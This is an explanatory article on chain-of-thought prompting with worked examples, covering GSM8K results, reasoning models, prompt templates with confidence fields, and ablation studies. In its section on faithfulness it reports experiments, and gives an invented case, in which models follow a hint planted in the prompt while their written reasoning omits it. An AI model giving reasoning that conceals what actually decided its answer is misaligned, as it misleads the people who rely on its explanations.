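# Chain-of-Thought Prompting with Worked Examples: Structured Reasoning and Stated Confidence in Language Models

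## Worked examples, written reasoning and stated confidence

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers a question. In its original form, the user puts a few solved problems in the prompt (the text the model receives), each with its reasoning written out, and the model follows the same pattern on a new problem. The prompt can also require the model to label the parts of its output, so that a program can find the answer, and to give a numerical estimate of its confidence. The technique got its name in 2022, when models usually gave only an answer unless the prompt led them to do more. Leading models now reason at length by default, so it is less clear what the examples add. It also remains unclear how far a user can rely on the model's written reasoning and stated confidence.

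### How written steps can change an answer

A language model uses patterns learned from a very large body of text to estimate which token is likely to come next. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one and adds it to the end of the text. The model then runs again on the longer text. A 200-token reply takes 200 of these rounds, and the input to each round includes the user's words and everything the model has written so far.

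Let x be the prompt, r the written reasoning and a the answer. A model that answers at once draws its answer from P(a | x), the probability of each answer given only the prompt. A model that reasons first draws r from P(r | x) and then draws its answer from P(a | x, r), the probability of each answer given both the prompt and the reasoning. If the two sets of answer probabilities differ, the reasoning has changed how likely each answer is. If they are nearly identical, the model would have answered the same way without the reasoning. Much of the dispute about chain of thought is over which of these happens on which tasks.

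There are good reasons to expect intermediate steps to matter on hard problems. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) points out that a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, has a fixed number of layers. It therefore does a fixed amount of work before each token, however hard the problem. Writing out intermediate steps gives the model more computation and stores partial results where it can look them up. To add 29 and 57, a model using the paper's "scratchpad" first writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and only then writes 86, whose digits are both already on the page.

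### Learning from examples in the prompt

Until about 2020, the usual way to adapt a language model to a task was fine-tuning, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples. This changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) showed how much a large model could do without changing its weights. They gave their model, GPT-3, the task as text. For example, a prompt might contain an instruction to translate English to French, then some English words with their French equivalents, and end with the English word "cheese". The most likely continuation is then a French word.

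A prompt like this, with several examples before the question, is a few-shot prompt. A zero-shot prompt has instructions but no examples, and a one-shot prompt has one example. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit in the 2,048 tokens GPT-3 could process at once. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

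Researchers call this in-context learning, but Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one it met in training. If it mostly recognises tasks, an example works by indicating what kind of text should follow, and its form may matter more than its exact content. Either way, examples can clarify the format when an instruction is vague. Brown and colleagues note that even a person could interpret a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash in several ways without seeing a sample of the table.

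### The tennis-ball example

The idea of writing out a solution before the answer predates prompting. Ling and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, collected about 100,000 algebra problems with worked solutions and trained a model to write the solution before choosing the answer. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school-level problems with solutions in ordinary language, which became a standard test for such models. A model with 6 billion weights solved 20.6% of the test problems when they fine-tuned it on the full solutions, and 5.2% when they trained it to give only the final answer.

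Both projects needed many written solutions for training. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put the solutions in the prompt instead, where a handful were enough. Nye and colleagues had already tried scratchpads in few-shot prompts for polynomials and short programs. Wei and colleagues used plain sentences instead of a fixed notation, and applied the method to word problems, commonsense questions and puzzles with letters and coins. Each of their examples contains a question, the reasoning and the answer. The table compares an ordinary prompt with a chain-of-thought prompt, using a slightly shortened version of their best-known example.

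| | Ordinary few-shot prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Example: question | Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many does he have now? | The same |
| Example: reasoning | None | Roger had 5 balls to begin with. Two cans of 3 make 6. 5 + 6 = 11. |
| Example: answer | 11 | 11 |
| New question | A cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. How many does it have? | The same |
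| Model's output | 27 (wrong) | 23 − 20 = 3 apples were left. With 6 more, 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9. (right) |

The example doesn't involve apples or subtraction, so the model cannot have copied the solution from it. The model instead picks up the method of working in steps. Eight such examples, written by hand, more than doubled the GSM8K scores of the largest models that Wei and colleagues tried. Smaller models gained nothing because they wrote fluent steps that did not make sense. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the model size needed to benefit has been falling since then, partly because developers now fine-tune models to work in steps.

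*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that the examples were not strictly necessary. The researchers gave none and instead added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question. They prompted the model twice. The first prompt produced the reasoning, and the second combined the question, that reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" for the model to complete. Few-shot prompts do not need the second stage, because the examples already show the model how to end its answer.

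Kojima and colleagues also ran the few-shot versions, which makes it possible to pull the effect of examples apart from the effect of reasoning. These are the shares of problems that one version of GPT-3 solved on GSM8K and on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems:

| | GSM8K, answer only | GSM8K, with reasoning | MultiArith, answer only | MultiArith, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
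| No examples | 10.4% | 40.7% | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| Eight examples | 15.6% | 48.7% | 33.8% | 93.0% |

On GSM8K, writing out reasoning raised accuracy by 30 to 33 percentage points, and worked examples raised it by 5 to 8. On MultiArith, the gains were about 60 points and 14 to 16 points. Even in 2022, then, most of the benefit came from having the model write steps. Either worked examples or a step-by-step instruction could get it to do so, and the examples added a moderate gain of their own. Kojima and colleagues ran each few-shot condition only once, so the smaller differences deserve some caution. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, the step-by-step instruction lowered the score from 68.8% to 64.6%. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GSM8K had become too easy to tell strong models apart.

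### Reasoning models

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before it replies, even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward in earlier attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of the problems on a single try, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general-purpose model, solved 12%.

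OpenAI published few details of the training. The Chinese company DeepSeek published far more in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), including an experiment in which it trained a model called R1-Zero without worked solutions. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. A program rewarded attempts for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer between the required markers, and training then made the better-than-average attempts more likely. Nobody graded the reasoning itself. R1-Zero's single-try score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its reasoning grew much longer. The reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Mainly to make it more readable, DeepSeek began the training of the final model, R1, with several thousand examples of reasoning in a more human style.

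Reasoning models change what a test of worked examples can measure. With the GPT-3 of 2022, removing the examples usually removed the reasoning too. A reasoning model still reasons without them, so any benefit from the examples has to come from something else. DeepSeek found that few-shot prompts consistently made R1 worse, and recommended describing the problem directly. That result does not show that current models have stopped learning from examples. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports a test in which the researchers told models to answer without explanation and turned their reasoning off or down. On a puzzle about positions in a graph, GPT-6.1-Terra, a recent OpenAI model, passed 80% accuracy with 32 examples in the prompt, well above its accuracy with none. Examples still provide useful information, but it is unclear how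 much of it a model needs once it can reason its way to the answer.

Researchers can no longer run the simple 2022 comparison, with and without reasoning, on some of the strongest systems. According to OpenAI's current developer guide, GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests to set its reasoning effort to "none", and Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists Claude Opus 5.5 among the models whose reasoning is always on.

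OpenAI's models may write a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, which take up space in the context window but are hidden from the user. When a prompt asks such a model to show its reasoning, the model will therefore often write a second account after the hidden one. This account may summarize the hidden reasoning accurately, or it may omit whatever determined the answer.

### Accuracy, faithfulness and calibration

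Writing the reasoning before the answer does not guarantee that the reasoning shows how the model reached it. Ling and colleagues argued that their model's solutions were more "faithful" than explanations written afterward, because the answer came out of the solution. But *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers planted a hint in the prompt, and models that reasoned before answering frequently gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. A correct answer does not guarantee sound reasoning either. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that ended in the right answer and found that two had got there by coincidence.

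Stated confidence needs the same care, because a model writes "95%" as it writes any other tokens, and nothing in that process forces the figure to match how often the model is right. The figure is also distinct from the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens while it writes. Cobbe and colleagues, for instance, saw their model grow overconfident as they trained it longer on the same problems. They were describing how little its repeated attempts varied, since the model never stated a confidence figure.

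A prompt that asks for an answer, reasoning and a confidence figure can thus succeed or fail in three separate ways:

- Accuracy is the share of answers that are right.
- Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what actually determined the answer.
- Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and accuracy, so that answers given 70% are right 70% of the time.

Reasoning can be correct but unfaithful, as an invented case shows. Suppose the apples question comes with a note saying that a teacher got 9. The model writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, answers 9, and states 95% confidence. The answer and every step are correct. If the note instead says that the teacher got 8, and nothing else changes, the model makes a subtraction error that brings the total to 8 and answers 8. It doesn't mention the note in either reply. The note evidently determined the answer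 both times, so the reasoning in the first reply was unfaithful even though its arithmetic was correct.

Judging whether 95% was the right confidence takes more than one answer. Suppose the model gets 100 such questions, follows the note every time, and states 95% confidence in each answer. If the notes are correct for 60 of the questions, the model gets 60 right and its confidence is 35 points too high. Teaching it to state 60% would make it perfectly calibrated on this set, but its answers would be no more accurate and its reasoning no more faithful.

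## How the prompts are written: examples, output tags and a confidence field

The tennis-ball prompt of 2022 contained only questions, reasoning and answers. Researchers have since added instructions, requests for a confidence figure, and fixed output tags that label each part of the response. Many papers print their prompts in an appendix, where the exact wording shows what each part of the prompt is for.

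### A prompt built from subquestions

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) wanted reasoning that a person could check. They had the model split each question into smaller questions and answer those first, instead of writing free-form steps. All but one of them worked at Anthropic, and they used a close relative of Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model.

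In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes all the subquestions and their answers in one go. The prompt opens with an instruction to make each subquestion self-contained, avoid trivial ones, and put subquestions in `sub_q` tags and their answers in `sub_a` tags. Once the model has the information it needs, it must write an empty `FIN` tag. According to the instruction, the model's score will depend on how simple, concise and correct its subquestions are, as well as on its final answer.

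The instruction ends with a question about whether the model understands. The researchers wrote the reply themselves, as a short acknowledgement in the model's voice that repeats the rules about tags. The rules therefore appear twice before the first example, and the model continues a conversation in which it seems to have already agreed to them. This is a plausible reason for including the acknowledgement, but the researchers did not measure its effect.

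The worked examples come next. One asks for the sum of the largest prime number and the largest odd number between 1 and 10. Slightly reworded, its reasoning looks like this:

| Subquestion (`sub_q`) | Answer (`sub_a`) |
|---|---|
| Which numbers from 1 to 10 are prime? | 2, 3, 5, 7 |
| What is the largest of 2, 3, 5 and 7? | 7 |
| Which numbers from 1 to 10 are odd? | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 |
| What is the largest of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9? | 9 |
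| What is 7 + 9? | 16 |

Each subquestion repeats the numbers it needs, so someone could answer it without seeing the others. The `FIN` tag that follows is empty because it only marks the end of the reasoning. When it appears, the program sends the next message.

That message asks for "the single, most likely answer choice". The program also writes the start of the model's reply, up to the opening bracket before the letter, so the model only has to add A, B, C, D or E. This makes the answer easy to extract, but forces the model to choose even if its reasoning reached no conclusion. The separate answer stage also let Radhakrishnan and colleagues cut or corrupt the reasoning and then ask for the answer again. In these tests, the answers depended more on subquestions than on ordinary reasoning steps.

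The examples for ordinary chain of thought use different tags from the subquestion examples, and their reasoning also names the right choice before the final message, where the model has to give it. The model can therefore learn to copy its own conclusion. In the subquestion examples, the reasoning ends with 16, which the model still has to match to a letter.

### Letting the model answer "Unknown"

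The other version, factored decomposition, sends each subquestion to the model in a separate conversation that does not include the original question. The model puts its answer in a `result` tag. It may write "Unknown" if it doesn't know and can't make a reasonable guess, or if it lacks the context. One example shows this with a question that asks for a dog's name without indicating which dog. Another counts the primes below 5 in numbered steps before giving the result, which shows the model that it can reason outside the tag while a program reads only what is inside.

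"Unknown" is a very coarse statement of confidence. It separates answers from non-answers, but a well-known fact and a lucky guess look the same.

The final prompt contains the original question and all the subquestions and answers. It describes the answers as "carefully selected for their correctness and accuracy" and tells the model to defer to them entirely, although in the tests the model had written the answers itself. An instruction to defer should make the final answer follow the reasoning more closely, so it may explain part of the gain in faithfulness that Radhakrishnan and colleagues report for this version.

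### Where the 14 examples came from

Radhakrishnan and colleagues used the same 14 questions in all their few-shot prompts. They began with a few simple questions they wrote by hand for factored decomposition, then added questions from the training sets of the four benchmarks they planned to use. They tried to keep the set varied. The benchmarks cover general knowledge, elementary science and common misconceptions.

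While developing the prompts, the researchers read the model's reasoning and changed the examples to correct its mistakes. One recurring mistake was writing subquestions that made no sense on their own. The instruction for factored decomposition warns the model not to write "the teacher" or "the father" without explaining who that is, apparently to prevent the same mistake. To get good reasoning for the examples, the researchers either sampled from a model until it wrote a valid version or edited the steps by hand.

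This is a sensible way to write a prompt, but it doesn't show why the prompt works, which of the 14 examples mattered, or whether five would have been enough. The examples also came from the same collections as the test questions, so they probably resembled the test more closely than most users' examples would resemble their real questions. The researchers had chosen the set to suit factored decomposition, which could have put ordinary chain of thought at a disadvantage. Ordinary chain of thought still scored highest, with 86.0% of answers right, against 85.6% for subquestions in one go and 81.8% for factored decomposition.

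The published prompt also contains an error, though evidently not one that made it unusable. In the factored version of the prime-number example, the second subquestion refers to its own answer when it should refer to the first subquestion's answer.

### Templates that ask for confidence

None of these prompts includes an instruction to give confidence as a number. The prompts in three 2026 papers do, because those papers are about training models to state their confidence more accurately. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo et al., 2026) uses three versions of the same instruction, each with a different confidence scale. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2026) adds one line to its existing templates for chemistry questions and tool use. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen et al., 2026) puts the confidence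 line after a special marker that follows the answer.

| Template | Form of the confidence | Sample value in the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, decimal | Number from 0 to 1 with exactly two decimals, in a confidence tag | Only the pattern "0.xx" |
| Wang and colleagues, integer | Whole number from 0 to 9, in a confidence tag | Only the letter X |
| Wang and colleagues, verbal | "Low", "medium" or "high", in a confidence tag | None |
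| Zhang and colleagues | Number from 0.0 to 1.0, on a plain line that starts with "Confidence:" | None |
| Ma and colleagues | Number from 0 to 1, on one line after a marker | 0.83 |

All of them put the confidence last. They are zero-shot prompts, with no solved problems, so they provide no evidence on what happens when worked examples include confidence figures.

Some differences in wording could affect the confidence values. Ma and colleagues define 0 as "complete uncertainty". But if the number is a probability, 0 means that the answer is certainly wrong, and complete uncertainty about a yes-or-no question would be 0.5. Their sample value might also draw the model towards figures near 0.83, although they did not test this. A pattern such as "0.xx" shows the required form without suggesting a value. In the tool-use template, Zhang and colleagues ask how likely the chosen action is to succeed,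 not how likely an answer is to be correct, so the instruction has to specify which probability is wanted.

To compare the scales, Wang and colleagues converted them all to numbers between 0 and 1. They divided the integers by 9 and counted low, medium and high as 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, separately with each scale, rewarding both correct answers and accurate confidence. The table shows the results. A discrimination score of 50 means confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 100 means perfect separation. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

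| Scale | Maths: discrimination | Maths: calibration error | General questions: discrimination | General questions: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium, high | 73.6 | 17.7 | 64.2 | 24.1 |
| 0 to 9 | 79.0 | 14.7 | 67.0 | 26.3 |
| Two decimals | 81.8 | 14.1 | 68.7 | 32.8 |

The decimal scale separated right from wrong answers best in both areas. With only three labels, the verbal scale produces many ties, and answers that share a label cannot be ranked. On general questions, however, the labels had the smallest calibration error, probably because the conversion caps them at 75% and the model was overconfident, getting fewer than half of these questions right. On easy questions, the same cap would make calibration worse. If 95% of the "high" answers were right, the scale would be 20 points too low.

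The model was specially trained for each scale, so the results may not carry over to a model given only the instruction. They do support using decimals for deciding which answers to trust.

### A complete prompt

The prompt below combines these parts for short questions with a numerical answer. It is new, so nobody has tested it as a whole. The program replaces the words in curly brackets with the question.

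```
Answer the question at the end. Write three parts, in the
same order and with the same tags as in the examples.

steps: Work through the question. Note anything that is
missing or unclear.
answer: Write one number and nothing else. Always give your
best answer, even if you are unsure.
confidence: Write the probability that your answer is
correct, from 0.00 (certainly wrong) to 1.00 (certainly
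right), with two decimals.

<examples>
<example>
Question: A baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls and sells 31
rolls. How many are left?
<steps>4 trays of 12 make 4 x 12 = 48 rolls.
48 - 31 = 17.</steps>
<answer>17</answer>
<confidence>0.98</confidence>
</example>
<example>
Question: A shop sells pens in packs of 4, 5 or 10. Tom buys
2 packs of the same size. How many pens does he buy?
<steps>The pack size is missing. The total could be
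2 x 4 = 8, 2 x 5 = 10 or 2 x 10 = 20. Nothing favours one
size, so each total has a chance of about 1 in 3. I will
choose 10.</steps>
<answer>10</answer>
<confidence>0.33</confidence>
</example>
</examples>

Question: {new question}
```

The prompts put the reasoning before the answer because steps can only influence an answer that the model writes after them. The order matters less with reasoning models, which may have reached an answer before they write the visible steps.

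In all three papers from 2026, the model states its confidence after its answer. It can then rate the particular answer it gave and take into account any doubts that came up in the steps. A number given at the start could only predict whether the model would get the question right.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also wrote their examples in the exact format they wanted for the output. If the instruction specified two decimals and an example showed "about 90%", the model could follow either pattern, and the program would have to recognise both. This choice is based on design reasoning, as is the decision to explain each tag once and leave the rest to the examples.

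**One example has low confidence.** If every example ended in 0.95 or more, the model might treat a high number as part of the format. Models already tend to give high numbers. When Wang and colleagues asked three small open models for their confidence, fewer than 5% of the responses were below 0.5. None of the three papers tested whether a low-confidence example helps, so this choice too is based on design reasoning. Readers can check the confidence figure in the pens question, since one of three equally likely totals has a probability of 0.33. But the question only demonstrates uncertainty caused by missing information. A fuller prompt would also include a hard question that gives all the information but that the model often gets wrong.

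The 0.98 for the bread rolls is a judgement. A more careful user could run the model on that question many times and use the share of correct answers instead. Zhang and colleagues do something similar during training, replacing the model's stated confidence with its measured success rate on the question.

The instruction asks for a best answer in every case and doesn't allow "Unknown", because a low confidence number gives the same information and more. With a number such as 0.33, users can set their own threshold for which answers to accept and which to check. Where a wrong answer does serious damage, it may be safer to allow "Unknown" as well as a low number.

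The program that reads the output (the parser) also needs rules for when something is missing. These are again design choices:

- If there is no answer tag, or more than one, the program sends the question again. If the second attempt fails too, it counts the question as wrong and records a format failure.
- If only the confidence is missing, the program counts the answer towards accuracy but leaves it out of the calibration figures. It should not fill in 0.50, which would be a statement the model never made.
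- If the number is outside the range, such as 95, the program treats it as missing. It could mean 0.95, but the rule for such cases has to be in place before anyone sees the results.
- If only the steps are missing, the answer and the confidence still count, and the program flags the response because nobody can check how the model got there.

Such failures are uncommon but can distort a comparison. Ma and colleagues found that 1.60% of responses broke their format before training and 0.15% after training with an added penalty. At the higher rate, a test of 1,000 questions would have 16 failures. If the model gets 700 of the other 984 right, its accuracy is 70.0% with the failures counted as wrong and 71.1% with them left out. Leaving them out is more misleading if most of them come from hard questions, for instance because the model reaches its length limit before it writes an answer. Wang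 and colleagues discard malformed or overlong responses when they build their training data, which makes sense for training but would overstate the model's accuracy in a test.

### Choosing the examples

Two examples are enough to show a format but rarely cover a task. The prompt writer has to choose the examples' difficulty, variety, similarity to the new question, number and order. The explanations below are mostly reasoning about design.

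Very easy examples show the format but little of the method, while a set of only hard examples may lead the model to write long solutions to simple questions. The first three examples that Radhakrishnan and colleagues print contain three, one and five subquestions, which demonstrates that the length of a solution depends on the question.

Examples should differ in everything the model should not copy. In those three examples, the right choices are C, A and D, and the number of choices is four, two and five. If the right choice were always A, the model might learn the position instead of the method. The researchers used that pattern as a deliberate distraction in one of their tests. To get variety from a large collection of solved problems, a program can group similar problems and take one from each group.

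A program can instead choose examples that resemble each new question. It converts the question and each solved problem into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and picks the problems closest to the question. These examples are likely to show methods that apply. But a near-copy of the question with a different answer may lead the model to repeat that answer, and the user needs a large collection of reliable solutions. Changing the examples each time also costs more, because AI companies can store text that a program sends repeatedly at the start of its prompts and charge less for it. OpenAI's *Prompting* reports savings of up to 75% in cost and 80% in waiting time.

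There is no standard number of examples. Wei and colleagues used eight for word problems, and Brown and colleagues used up to 100 examples without reasoning. Reasoning makes each example longer, so fewer fit in a prompt of the same length. A practical approach is to add examples while they improve results on a set of questions reserved for testing the prompt, and then to measure the final accuracy on different questions. Otherwise the score partly reflects how well the writer fitted the prompt to those questions.

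The order of the examples can affect the answer because the last example sits right next to the new question. In the prompt above, the low-confidence example comes last, which could lower the model's stated confidence. Running the same questions with the two examples swapped would show how large the effect is.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI recommend

Anthropic calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control the format, tone and structure of Claude's output. It advises users to choose examples that are close to the real task and varied enough to cover unusual cases, and to wrap them in example tags that separate them from the instructions. On an older page, Anthropic says that no particular tag names work best and recommends names that fit the content and stay the same throughout the prompt.

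OpenAI is more reserved about examples. Its help pages tell users to start with a zero-shot prompt, add a few examples if that fails, and fine-tune the model only if neither works. When users include examples, OpenAI suggests putting them in the user's message instead of the system instructions, in a compact block that is easy to update.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* recommends trimming prompts that already work. It advises users to remove one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, rerun the same tests, and keep the examples that express a product requirement or correct a measured weakness. In a sample of OpenAI's internal tests on coding agents, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15% and cut the number of tokens by 41 to 66%. Those prompts left out repeated instructions and tool descriptions as well as examples, so the figures do not show the effect of removing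 examples alone. The figures also apply to GPT-5.6, and OpenAI has since published a separate guide, *Using GPT-6*.

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree less about examples than it seems. Anthropic stresses that examples help with format and consistency, while OpenAI warns against keeping examples that no longer improve the output. Both approaches depend on testing the prompt with and without the examples.

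Anthropic's advice on written reasoning has changed more. On an older page, Anthropic suggested putting the desired reasoning inside tags in the examples so that Claude would reason similarly. Anthropic still says that worked examples shape how Claude reasons, but now recommends giving the problem, the method and the expected answer. It prefers general instructions to a detailed plan because Claude's own reasoning is often better than what a person would prescribe. It also warns that several recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, may decline a prompt that asks them to write out their reasoning.

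The complete prompt above asks for that. For those models, a user could delete the steps part from the instruction and the required output, and add a line to each example describing the method, such as "multiply the trays by the rolls per tray, then subtract the rolls sold". The model would reason separately before it replies, and the parser would extract only the answer and the confidence.

The 2023 prompt would need changes as well. Radhakrishnan and colleagues got a single-letter answer by writing the start of the model's final reply, but Anthropic's interface has returned an error for this since the Claude 4.6 models. Anthropic suggests using structured outputs instead, a feature that restricts the reply to a format the user defines, such as a field that accepts only the letters A to E. The same feature could hold the answer and confidence fields. It would prevent most missing tags, but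 the number in a field could still be wrong.

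## Experiments that alter the worked examples

Testing a prompt with and without its worked examples shows whether they help, but not which part of them helps. To find out, researchers run ablations. They remove or damage one part of every example, such as the reasoning or the answer, keep the rest, and measure how much accuracy falls.

### Which models gained, and from what

Wei and colleagues ran several ablations in the paper that introduced chain-of-thought prompting. They first gave the same eight handwritten examples to five families of models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex, and Google's LaMDA, PaLM and UL2. The table gives the share of GSM8K problems that some of these models solved.

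| Model | Weights (billions) | Answer only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| LaMDA | 8 | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 137 | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| UL2 | 20 | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| PaLM | 8 | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| Codex | Not given | 19.7% | 63.1% |

Writing out reasoning made the smallest models slightly worse. Wei and colleagues concluded that the gains begin at around 100 billion weights, but in their results it tripled PaLM's score at 62 billion weights, while LaMDA, with more than twice as many, reached only 14.3%. Size was probably not the only factor, since the models also differed in their training.

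The researchers then tested three simpler explanations for the gains by changing what the examples showed. These are the results for the largest LaMDA model. SVAMP is a set of easier word problems, and the last-letters task asks the model to join the final letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn".

| What the examples show | GSM8K | SVAMP | Last letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 29.5% | 5.8% |
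| An equation, then the answer | 5.4% | 35.1% | Not tested |
| A row of dots, then the answer | 6.4% | 28.0% | 7.2% |
| The answer, then the reasoning | 6.1% | 30.7% | 0.0% |
| The reasoning, then the answer | 14.3% | 36.7% | 77.5% |

The equation-only prompt tests whether the model just needs an equation to evaluate. On SVAMP, where problems usually take one or two steps, the equation alone produced most of the gain. On GSM8K it produced none, presumably because the model needs to reason in words to work out which equation to write.

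Having the model write dots tests whether the extra computation that comes with more tokens helps by itself. The dots did not help, so extra computation cannot be the whole explanation. But this was a mild test. The model wrote only as many dots as the equation had characters, far fewer tokens than a written solution, and it had no training in using them. Unlike a scratchpad, dots also cannot store partial results.

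Putting the reasoning after the answer in the examples tests whether they help only by activating relevant knowledge. The prompt contains the same reasoning, but the model has to answer before it writes any of its own. In this test, the gain from chain-of-thought prompting disappeared. To get the gain, the model therefore has to write meaningful steps before it answers, but the test doesn't show whether the steps in the examples need to be good.

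Wei and colleagues also found that the exact wording of the examples mattered little for word problems but could matter a great deal on other tasks. On GSM8K word problems, LaMDA scored 14.3% with the original examples, and 15.5% and 17.6% when two co-authors wrote their own reasoning for the same eight questions. Examples taken from the GSM8K training set gave just under 13%. On puzzles about whether a coin is still heads up after several people have or haven't flipped it, LaMDA scored 99.6% with one author's examples and 71.4% with another's. Two co-authors failed to write examples that worked for reversing a list of five items, but with a third co-author's examples the model solved the task perfectly.

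### Examples with invalid reasoning

All of those authors were trying to write correct solutions. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, deliberately wrote bad ones. (This is a different team from the one that compared confidence scales.) They started from the eight examples by Wei and colleagues, edited them lightly, and rewrote the reasoning in each so that it no longer supported the answer. They also made versions that were damaged in other ways. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The question is how many they have left. Slightly shortened, four of the versions are:

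| Version | Reasoning in the example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Together they had 32 + 42 = 74. After eating 35, they had 74 − 35 = 39. | 39 |
| Invalid | Her sister had 42 − 32 = 10 more than Leah. After eating 35, since 10 + 35 = 45, they had 45 − 6 = 39. | 39 |
| No coherence | After eating 32 + 42 = 74, they had 32. Leah first had 74 − 35 = 39 and her sister 35. So in total they had 42. | 39 |
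| No relevance | Patricia is donating 19 inches of hair and wants to keep 31. She needs 19 + 31 = 50 and has 29, so she must grow 50 − 29 = 21. | 21 |

Wang and colleagues define the last two properties as follows:

- Reasoning has relevance if it is based on the question. It uses the numbers given there, refers to the same people and things, and tries to find what the question asks for.
- Reasoning has coherence if its steps are in the right order, so that no step depends on something that only appears later.

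The invalid version has both. It starts from 32 and 42, is about Leah and her sister, and builds each step on earlier ones. But the difference between 32 and 42 doesn't help solve the problem, and the 6 has no basis.

To remove relevance, the researchers put in random numbers and wording from the solution to another problem. To remove coherence, they shuffled the numbers and phrases. They made each change separately, starting from the valid examples.

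Their main model was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. They also tested its successor, text-davinci-003, as well as PaLM and Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on many tasks. The table shows accuracy on 800 test questions from GSM8K.

| Reasoning in the examples | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
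| None | 15.4% | 15.2% | 15.0% | 21.8% |
| Valid | 48.5% | 54.5% | 37.0% | 63.8% |
| Invalid | 39.5% | 51.5% | 31.8% | 64.4% |
| No coherence | 23.1% | 31.0% | 24.1% | 64.2% |
| No relevance | 11.0% | 16.2% | 16.4% | 64.5% |

Valid reasoning in the worked examples raised text-davinci-002's score by 33 points, and invalid reasoning still raised it by 24. Irrelevant reasoning led to a lower score than no reasoning. The researchers read 20 of the solutions the model wrote after irrelevant examples and found that 15 were about something other than the question, often a stock topic such as cats and dogs or passengers on buses.

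The model did not copy the faulty logic of the invalid examples. When it got the right answer, it nearly always used sound steps, and its mistakes were of the same kinds as with valid examples. If it had been learning how to solve word problems from the prompt, the eight invalid solutions should have led it to reason badly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly acquired the ability in training. In their view, the examples prompt the model to use that ability and show it that the output should be a series of ordered, relevant steps leading to an answer.

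Flan-PaLM's results fit this explanation well. Its extra training had included arithmetic problems with written reasoning, so it had already learned both the method and the form. It scored about 64% with any kind of reasoning in the examples, even irrelevant reasoning.

### Why validity still counts

Wang and colleagues say invalid examples keep more than 80 to 90% of the performance of valid ones. On GSM8K, accuracy was 39.5% with invalid examples and 48.5% with valid ones, but the model scored 15.4% with no reasoning. Invalid examples therefore kept 73% of the improvement over that baseline. The same calculation gives 76% for PaLM and 92% for text-davinci-003.

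The nine-point loss is also too large to be chance. On 196 of the 800 questions, text-davinci-002 was right with one prompt and wrong with the other. It was right with the valid prompt on 134 of these and with the invalid prompt on 62. If the two prompts were equally good, each number should be about 98, and the actual split is about five standard deviations away from that. Wang and colleagues take the 62 as a sign that validity has no strong connection to the quality of the output, but the full split shows that valid reasoning clearly helped this model. For the newer text-davinci-003, the loss was only three points, which could be chance, so valid reasoning may have helped it less.

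The eight invalid arithmetic examples are also only partly invalid. They use the wrong operations, but every equation is calculated correctly, and the stated answer is always the last number calculated. Seven of the eight answers are right, and the other gives 37 golf balls instead of 33. The examples therefore still demonstrate accurate arithmetic and show that the answer should come from the steps.

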